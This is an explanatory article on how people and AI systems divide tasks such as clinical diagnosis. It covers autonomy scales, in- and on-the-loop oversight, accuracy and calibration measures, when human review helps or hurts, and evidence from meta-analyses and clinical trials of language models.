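# Human-AI configurations: how AI autonomy and human judgment affect the quality and reliability of results

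## What is a human-AI configuration, and how is its output judged?

A human-AI configuration is how a person and an AI system divide a task. It specifies who works first, what information each has, who decides the answer and who checks the result. In one configuration, a radiologist consults a program before signing a report, while in another, a hospital lets the same program clear some scans without a radiologist. Researchers also use the terms human-AI interaction, collaboration and teaming.

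Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, attributed growing interest in such arrangements to the limits of both full automation and unaided human work. Full automation raises safety, ethical and legal objections in fields like healthcare and criminal justice, while people working alone can be slow and inaccurate. They surveyed more than 100 papers on people making decisions with AI help, with tasks ranging from assessing cancer images to counting jellybeans in a picture. The studies differed so much in their tasks, types of help and measures of success that Lai and colleagues called for common frameworks to make the results comparable. Medicine and scientific research now supply much of the useful evidence, because investigators in those fields have tried different arrangements on the same tasks.

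### One patient's file, five arrangements

Suppose a clinic receives the file of a 58-year-old patient who has been short of breath for two weeks. The file contains a medical history, blood results and a chest X-ray. The clinic needs a diagnosis and a next step.

A doctor can handle a patient's file without AI. An AI can suggest a diagnosis, which the doctor may take or ignore. The AI can also write the whole assessment, which enters the record once the doctor signs it. In selective automation, the AI closes the files on which its confidence is high and passes the others to the doctor, which is called escalation. Or the AI can handle every file by itself, including ordering treatment.

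| Arrangement | Who reads first | Files a doctor sees | When a doctor checks the AI | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Doctor | All | No AI work to check | Doctor |
| AI advises | Either | All | While deciding | Doctor |
| AI drafts for approval | AI | All | Before the draft takes effect | Doctor, by signing or rewriting |
| AI settles some files | AI | Those the AI escalates | Before effect for escalated files, perhaps never for the rest | AI or doctor, depending on the file |
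| AI alone | AI | None, or a later sample | Afterwards, if at all | AI |

The word "either" in the second row covers two arrangements. The doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or see the AI's first. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first can pull the doctor's judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Two clinics that describe their AI as "advisory" may therefore get different results from the same doctors and software.

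The information on the screen also varies. Lai and colleagues divide AI assistance into separate elements, including the prediction, the system's confidence in it, an explanation, and figures on the model's overall performance. A clinic can switch each of these on or off. The AI usually has less information than the doctor, since the file may leave out what the doctor noticed when the patient walked in.

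Order and display together affect how independent the doctor's judgment is. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test of whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. A radiologist who reads a mammogram alongside the AI's marks on it could have. An intensive-care clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system perhaps could not, because the clinician has adopted the system's picture of a patient in danger. Overriding an alert replaces the system's answer but doesn't change that picture. A clinician who depends on the system in this way is a weaker check on it than the job title suggests.

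A configuration also determines which files reach a person. If the AI closes 700 of 1,000 files, the doctor reviews only the 300 that were hard for the AI, and won't see a mistake among the other 700 unless someone looks for it.

Checking can happen before an answer takes effect, while the AI is working, or long afterwards. Asynchronous oversight means a person reviews the AI's finished work later, but before it takes effect. But Baum and Laux reserve "asynchronous" for periodic review of work that has already taken effect, when a correction can affect only future cases, and they call delayed review before release "synchronous with latency". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight interfaces, uses the word in their sense.

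Decision authority, the right to settle the final answer or release the action, need not belong to the person responsible for the outcome. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide the path from data to consequence into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and judge each by different criteria. A prediction must be accurate and fair, and a recommendation must have proper grounds. A decision is judged by whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgment or acted by reflex, and an execution by whether the actor had permission and whether anyone can undo the act. In their view, a doctor who signs a draft unread has added nothing, and whoever is responsible for the recommendation is also responsible for the decision. They present this as an ethical position, not as settled law.

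Responsibility can also be spread across an institution. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. The radiologist spots a wrong output and changes that patient's report, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many reports, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The radiologist cannot see a pattern from one report, and the committee is too removed from individual cases to protect a particular patient.

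### Why a single number for autonomy misleads

Engineers have tried to rank human-AI configurations on a scale of AI autonomy, meaning how much the system does or decides without a person approving the particular case. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard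 to the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A program that fetches old scans and measures a shadow on the lung without being asked rates high on gathering and analysis, but low on deciding and acting if the doctor still chooses and orders the treatment. Another program might analyse nothing but book a follow-up whenever a certain word appears in a report. The two programs could have the same average level but fail in different ways.

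Four ratings are better than one, but Baum and Laux point out that they still measure degree, when the important difference is one of kind. Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, for example, but they lead to different outcomes if the doctor is called away to an emergency. At level 5 the patient's treatment is delayed, whereas at level 6 the order goes through when the veto period ends, although nobody has read it.

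A single level also doesn't show the order of work. A clinic whose doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and a clinic whose doctors see the AI's first can both be at level 4. A single level can't describe selective automation either. If a system acts alone on 70% of files and does nothing on the rest, calling it "about level 7" would be wrong. In a 2020 paper on the site of the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that one-dimensional levels represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. He also cited Sheridan's own surprise, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions. Such scales are still used, and medicine has a five-level one for clinical AI. They are useful as shorthand if the reader also learns which task and stage the number refers to.

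### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on AI policy uses different terms, based on the image of a loop. Baum and Laux define them most exactly. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces outputs by default and the person can stop, change or override them. The doctor who must sign every draft is in the loop, and the doctor who watches on a screen as the AI issues its own orders, with a button to halt them, is on the loop.

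Darapaneni and colleagues use *over the loop* for a person who sets the objectives and reviews overall results, such as a medical director who decides how confident the AI must be before it may close a file and then reads the monthly error figures. Baum and Laux have no separate category for this, but would count setting the limits as "anticipatory" control from on the loop, provided the director can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

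One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

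Other papers use these terms more loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), drawing on European Union guidelines from 2019, describes the human in the loop as someone who gives real-time feedback to guide or correct the system. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, that person could easily be on the loop. The paper also limits on-the-loop supervision to low-risk systems, which Baum and Laux do not. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the confusion to three separate origins: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to corporate greenwashing because it implies safety while leaving out what the human does.

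Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose employee reviews some 300 AI proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours without a break. The employee is in the loop by any definition, but 96 seconds may not be enough to find a mistake. Baum and Laux argue that oversight, properly speaking, belongs on the loop, where a person monitors the system and can stop it, so someone who approves everything by routine is not overseeing the system. This is persuasive as a definition, but it does not establish that a person monitoring the system catches more errors than one who approves each proposal. Baum and Laux themselves warn that monitoring demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

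### Measuring the quality of the output

Every measure of quality needs a reference answer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of specialists. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the configuration matches that answer, but it can make a configuration look better than it is. For example, suppose a clinic reviews 1,000 files, of which 100 belong to patients with heart failure. It flags 90 of those 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it finds, is 90%. It clears 720 of the 900 others, so its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 80%. It gets 810 of the 1,000 files right, so its accuracy is 81%. Marking every file "no heart failure" would give a higher accuracy, 90%, but a sensitivity of zero.

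Sensitivity and specificity have to be considered together, because a clinic can usually increase one and lower the other by changing how readily it flags people. In this example it flags 270 people, and two thirds of them are healthy.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation that answers stated with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. They measure calibration error by grouping cases by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If an AI is 90% confident on 100 files and right on 80 of them, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 60, the gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points.

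A doctor deciding which files to check needs more from an AI than good calibration. An AI that reports 80% confidence on every file and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which fifth is wrong. Suppose a second AI reports 95% confidence on half the files and 65% on the other half, and is right at those rates. Its overall accuracy is also 80%, but now the clinic knows which half to send to a doctor. This ability to separate likely successes from likely failures is called *discrimination*. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and the first AI scores 0.16 while the second scores about 0.14.

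Investigators can also use measures like these to test for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

### Quality and reliability

Quality is average performance over many cases, while reliability concerns the spread around that average, the worst cases, and what happens when the AI fails. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that tracks success) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). To measure consistency, they run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two AI systems with 50% accuracy can therefore differ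 in consistency. One might solve the same half of its tasks every time, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run. A supervisor can learn to work around the first system's weaknesses because they are fixed.

The same distinction applies to a person and an AI working together. In an invented example, two clinics each have 900 ordinary files and 100 unusual ones on which the AI tends to be wrong. In the "doctor-first" clinic, doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the "draft-first" clinic, they approve or correct the AI's draft diagnosis.

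| | Doctor-first clinic | Draft-first clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files right | 855 of 900 (95%) | 891 of 900 (99%) |
| Unusual files right | 95 of 100 (95%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| All files right | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

Both clinics make 50 mistakes, but the draft-first clinic makes 41 of them on unusual patients, while the doctor-first clinic makes only 5 on such patients. If those patients have the most to lose from a wrong diagnosis, the equal averages are not very reassuring. The averages also depend on how many files are unusual. If a new disease, or a new scanner the AI handles badly, made half of all files unusual, the doctor-first clinic would stay at 95% accuracy and the draft-first clinic would drop to 79%. If unusual files became rarer, the draft-first clinic would be more accurate than the doctor-first clinic.

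For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. A system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. When they tested 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. But they tested AI agents with no doctor reading the output. In a shared task, an AI's mistake becomes the clinic's mistake only if the person fails to catch it, so a trial of a configuration should report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

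## When do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

Suppose an AI answers a share p of cases correctly, and a person reviews every answer before it takes effect. The review raises accuracy when the AI was wrong and the person substitutes the right answer, which fixes an error. It lowers accuracy when the AI was right and the person substitutes a wrong answer, which spoils a correct one. Counting both gives

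team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × (share of AI errors fixed) − p × (share of correct AI answers spoiled)

This holds for any person and any AI because it follows from how accuracy is counted. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so it adds nothing to the sum.

A doctor reviewing an AI's answers might fix 30% of its errors and spoil 4% of its correct answers. If the AI is right on 700 of 1,000 files, the doctor fixes 90 of its 300 errors and spoils 28 correct answers. The team gets 762 files right, 6.2 percentage points more than the AI alone. If the AI is right on 900 files, the same doctor fixes 30 errors and spoils 36 correct answers, so the team gets 894 right, 0.6 points less than the AI alone.

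| AI alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 files | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 files | Team | Gain or loss against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 28 | 76.2% | +6.2 points |
| 80% | 60 | 32 | 82.8% | +2.8 points |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 89.4% | −0.6 points |
| 95% | 15 | 38 | 92.7% | −2.3 points |
| 99% | 3 | about 40 | 95.3% | −3.7 points |

The team's accuracy rises all the way down the table, so a clinic that keeps the same doctor and buys a better AI gets better results. But the AI improves faster than the team does, and once the AI's accuracy passes about 88%, the clinic would make fewer mistakes by using its answers unreviewed. A reviewer helps only if the fixing rate divided by the spoiling rate is greater than p/(1 − p). This threshold is 2.3 for an AI with 70% accuracy, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. A doctor who fixes 30% of the errors of a 99%-accurate AI improves on it only by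 spoiling fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 of its correct answers.

Complementarity requires the team to beat both the AI and the person working alone. If the doctor in the first row would get 80% of files right alone, the team's 76.2% is better than the AI's score but worse than the doctor's.

### Why the two rates change

The table holds the doctor's two rates fixed while the AI improves, but they are unlikely to stay fixed in practice. A doctor who comes to trust the AI will overrule it less often, spoiling fewer correct answers and fixing fewer errors. If the doctor trusts the AI completely, both rates fall to zero and the team performs exactly as well as the AI alone.

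The benefit of review also depends on the reviewer's effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a simpler formula in which a reviewer who tries harder catches more of the AI's errors and never spoils a correct answer, so review cannot do harm. That assumption is reasonable if the reviewer can verify an answer outright, for instance by running a piece of code, but less so if the reviewer has to interpret a faint shadow on an X-ray. The paper extends a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) and proves that if a reviewer's pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of getting any effort from the reviewer grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. For example, a reviewer who catches half of all errors adds 15 points to an AI with 70% accuracy but only half a point to one with 99%, so an employer would have to pay 30 times as much per point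 to make the same effort worthwhile.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, so over some range of AI ability, a better AI makes the overall results worse. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits as it improves, but more slowly. These results come from a mathematical model, not a study of real workers.

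A better AI also tends to stop making the mistakes that anyone would notice, and the questions it still gets wrong may be hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants the same questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception in a conversation. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The majority vote was right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between the two answers would have reached about 78%. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried chose by each side's stated confidence and reached 69.3%.

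They also took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be chance. The help therefore mostly led people to agree with the AI when it was right, which raised their accuracy to its level without correcting its mistakes. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have caught more errors on the science questions.

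### What 106 experiments found

An experiment can test for complementarity only if it measures the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, covering 106 experiments and 370 results. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

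The experiments used different measures of success, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 in favour of people with AI means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

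| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where the person alone was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

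The top two rows show why AI assistance can look like a success in one paper and a failure in another. People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the team, because the higher of the two solo scores may be partly luck.

Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85% of the results. Human-AI combinations did significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks, but there were only 34 creation results and their average effect could plausibly be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can leave the routine parts of creative work to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose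 between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but much too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone made the largest difference. For example, one experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When they identified birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

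Since the AI's accuracy was the same in both tasks, the difference must come from the people's fixing and spoiling rates. Participants scored four points below the AI on hotel reviews, so they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of its correct answers, or almost 17% if they fixed 30% of its errors. They scored 17 points above it on birds, so they must have fixed at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, though the experiment did not measure it directly.

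If this is right, people are least able to correct an AI in the tasks where it outperforms them, which are also the tasks where a clinic or company has most reason to use one. The results varied widely, though, and almost all the spread (97.7%) came from real differences among the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that keeping a person in the process can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided the person prevents rare but very serious errors. The doctor who lowers accuracy by 0.6 points might still be worth including if the 30 fixed errors are missed heart failures and the 36 spoiled answers lead only to an unnecessary blood test.

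### Newer AI, a similar shortfall

The AI systems in those experiments are old. Most were programs trained to classify or predict one thing, and the search for studies ended only months after ChatGPT's release. The problem may even have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and the results are updated as new papers appear. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g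 = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to g = −0.20.

So better AI has not closed the gap, possibly because a higher p leaves the reviewer with fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly change, as in the bookkeeping above. More encouragingly, experiments in the 2026 results came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. Because their agents accept only peer-reviewed work, the models in the analysis are generally older than those people use today.

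### Did participants have a chance to learn?

People can't learn when to trust an AI unless they find out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reply first posted in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argued that a lack of such feedback accounts for much of the shortfall in the 2024 meta-analysis. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded what participants had been able to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants that information.

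In studies with feedback, the average effect relative to the better of the two was slightly positive (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in studies without it. Neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations are useful mainly to people who can check, over many cases, whether the AI's explanations go with correct answers. Without that check, a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

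The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The favourable combination rests on 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better participants. Berger and colleagues say their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback. They checked whether the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis could explain the pattern, and the direction of the effect stayed the same each time.

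Learning that an AI is accurate overall is also different from learning which cases it gets wrong. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually moved towards the better-performing AI if they had informative signals to learn from. This brings a team closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it, people must learn to recognise the cases in which the AI fails, which become rarer as it improves. Such learning is even harder in medicine. A laboratory participant can see the right answer within seconds, while a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never hear what happened to a patient who went home with a clear scan.

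### Talking with the AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns an AI that gives an answer and a person who accepts or rejects it. With a chatbot, the person can also ask for the reasoning, point out a mistake or supply a missing fact. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and together they did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 39% by itself, still raised people's performance by an estimated 16 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o.

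Copying the AI's answers cannot explain all of this, since people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that with GPT-4o people went from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6%. These changes are measured against the person's own unaided answer, so they are not the formula's fixing and spoiling rates. Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same statistical method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. In that experiment, people who received the advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

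This is the best evidence here that the form of the exchange matters and that the negative average in the meta-analyses isn't inevitable. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from human judgment. A conversation gives the AI several attempts at a question and may draw out an answer that a single prompt would not, so the AI's score alone may understate what it could do. The two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation wasn't the only difference between them. Current models are also far stronger than GPT-4o, so they would leave people fewer errors to correct on questions like these.

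Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with the AI. Working with the AI was a partly separate skill, and people whose messages took account of what the AI knew or didn't know tended to be better at it. A hospital's best unaided diagnosticians may therefore not be the best at reviewing an AI's work.

### Clinicians working with language models

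Medicine has many studies of language models, but few can show whether a clinician and a model together beat the better of the two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies comparing clinicians who used a language model with clinicians who did not. Ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, but their outcomes differed so much that Wang and colleagues could combine only two or three studies at a time.

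Two studies measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the studies establish almost nothing about accuracy. Two others scored clinicians on diagnosis and management combined, and there the model added an average of 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). This average is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues calculated that a new study's result would likely fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving.

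The findings on clinical documents should worry a hospital more, because factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36% even though a model's help improved the quality of the documentation. A note can be clearer and more complete than a tired doctor's and still contain a false statement about the patient, so a trial that measures only writing quality would miss these errors. Wang and colleagues recommend that future trials prioritize errors and safety, and that interfaces show the model's uncertainty and make its statements easier to verify.

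Some of the studies compared the clinician alone, the model alone, and the two together. In these, clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. A later trial on kidney disease fits this pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report 37.2% accuracy for doctors alone, 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The assisted doctors did worse than GPT-5 mostly because they kept their own wrong diagnoses when the model had offered the right one. In the formula, keeping a wrong diagnosis this way counts as spoiling a correct AI answer, just as actively overriding one does.

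### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also use an AI badly even when they take it seriously and agree with it. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Because far more people are healthy than ill, someone flagged by either one has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. But if the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, such as a physical exam and a pattern in old lab results, someone flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* to show how informative two weak signals can be together.

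Now suppose the same shadow on the same X-ray prompted both the doctor and the AI to flag it. The AI's flag then adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83%. Economists and psychologists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how it affects people who get advice from an AI.

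In the model, a doctor has to estimate a number, such as the severity of an illness, and the loss is the average squared error. Before looking at the patient, the doctor knows how severe such cases usually are. The doctor then sees some clues about the patient and averages them, and the AI does the same with its own clues. The *precision* of each source is one divided by the variance of its errors, so more clues mean higher precision. Write τ₀ for the precision of the background knowledge, τ_H for the doctor's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The losses are then:

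- Doctor alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Doctor with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the loss the doctor would have if all the evidence really were separate. The other term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

For example, suppose the doctor sees eight clues and the AI sees four, three of which are among the doctor's eight, so the overlap is 0.75. Suppose also that the doctor's eight clues together have a precision of 1, as does the background knowledge. The AI's four clues then have a precision of 0.5. The doctor alone has a loss of 0.50. With the AI's estimate, T is 2.5 and the loss is 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. The AI's estimate makes the doctor slightly less accurate, even though it includes a clue the doctor lacked.

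The advice is still informative. A doctor who corrected perfectly for the overlap would reduce the loss to about 0.49. The advice could have reduced the loss by 0.01, but counting three clues twice added 0.03 to it. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and a broader family of similar measures, the effect of an AI on a decision always splits in this way, into the value of what the AI adds and a penalty for how the person misuses it.

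Whether the AI helps depends on both the overlap and its precision. With the doctor's clues and the background knowledge still at 1, the best arrangement changes as follows:

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | AI precision below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| 60% | AI precision below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 75% or more | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

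If the doctor already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, and the range in which the two together are best shrinks until it disappears. In every row, a sufficiently precise AI does better alone, which resembles the pattern in the meta-analyses. But in the model this happens only because the doctor never learns to allow for the overlap. A doctor who allowed for it perfectly would always do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. Real people presumably allow for it partly, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in actual medical work to future research.

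They also argue that a more capable AI won't necessarily have less overlap with the doctor. If it draws more clues from the same records and images as before, the share of its information that the doctor already has will stay roughly the same. Overlap changes when the AI gains a new kind of evidence, such as data from a sensor the doctor doesn't have, or when doctors focus on things the AI can't observe. They advise developers to train AI systems to predict what people miss. In the example with eight clues, a much weaker AI that reported only the one clue the doctor lacked would reduce the loss from 0.50 to 0.47, even for a doctor who never thinks about overlap.

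## Does it matter who gives an opinion first and who is held responsible?

Early trials of language models in diagnosis let doctors decide when to consult the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians in late 2023, giving them an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 however they liked. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it out of 19, with 15 points for naming three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, and 4 for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

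Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, based on only three runs through the cases. The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs beforehand, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of the gap may reflect skill at prompting.

Open access worked better in a trial on treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Its 92 physicians worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced their advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. Markers gave credit for good suggestions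 but deducted nothing for bad ones, which favours longer answers. It isn't clear why GPT-4 helped with treatment and not with diagnosis, because neither research team controlled how the physicians used it.

### A trial that varied the order

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, set out to control exactly that. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure, and tested it on the same six vignettes with 70 clinicians, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. In the "AI-second" group, 43 clinicians went through these steps:

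1. The clinician reads the case and writes a complete answer using the usual resources.
2. The clinician pastes the case and the answer into the system. The AI, under instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer, offers five possible diagnoses and seven next steps.
3. The AI produces a synthesis. This is a table of the candidate diagnoses that marks each as the clinician's, the AI's or both, with a short critique.
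4. The clinician can question the AI or argue with it, and then keeps or revises the original answer.

The 27 clinicians in the "AI-first" group pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before writing anything. They then got the synthesis only if they asked for it.

| Arrangement | Mean score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with usual resources | 75% | First answers of the AI-second group |
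| Clinician with AI second | 82% | Final answers of the same group |
| Clinician with AI first | 85% | Final answers of the AI-first group |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the AI's analyses from the AI-first group |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is a median.)

Both groups clearly did better with the AI than clinicians did with the usual resources, but no group worked without AI throughout. The baseline came from the AI-second group, so its 6.8-point gain compares the same people before and after they used the AI. Some of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. Measuring how much would have required a group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

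The trial randomly assigned the order of opinions, and the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of three points. The result makes a large advantage for AI-second unlikely, but it doesn't show that the order is unimportant.

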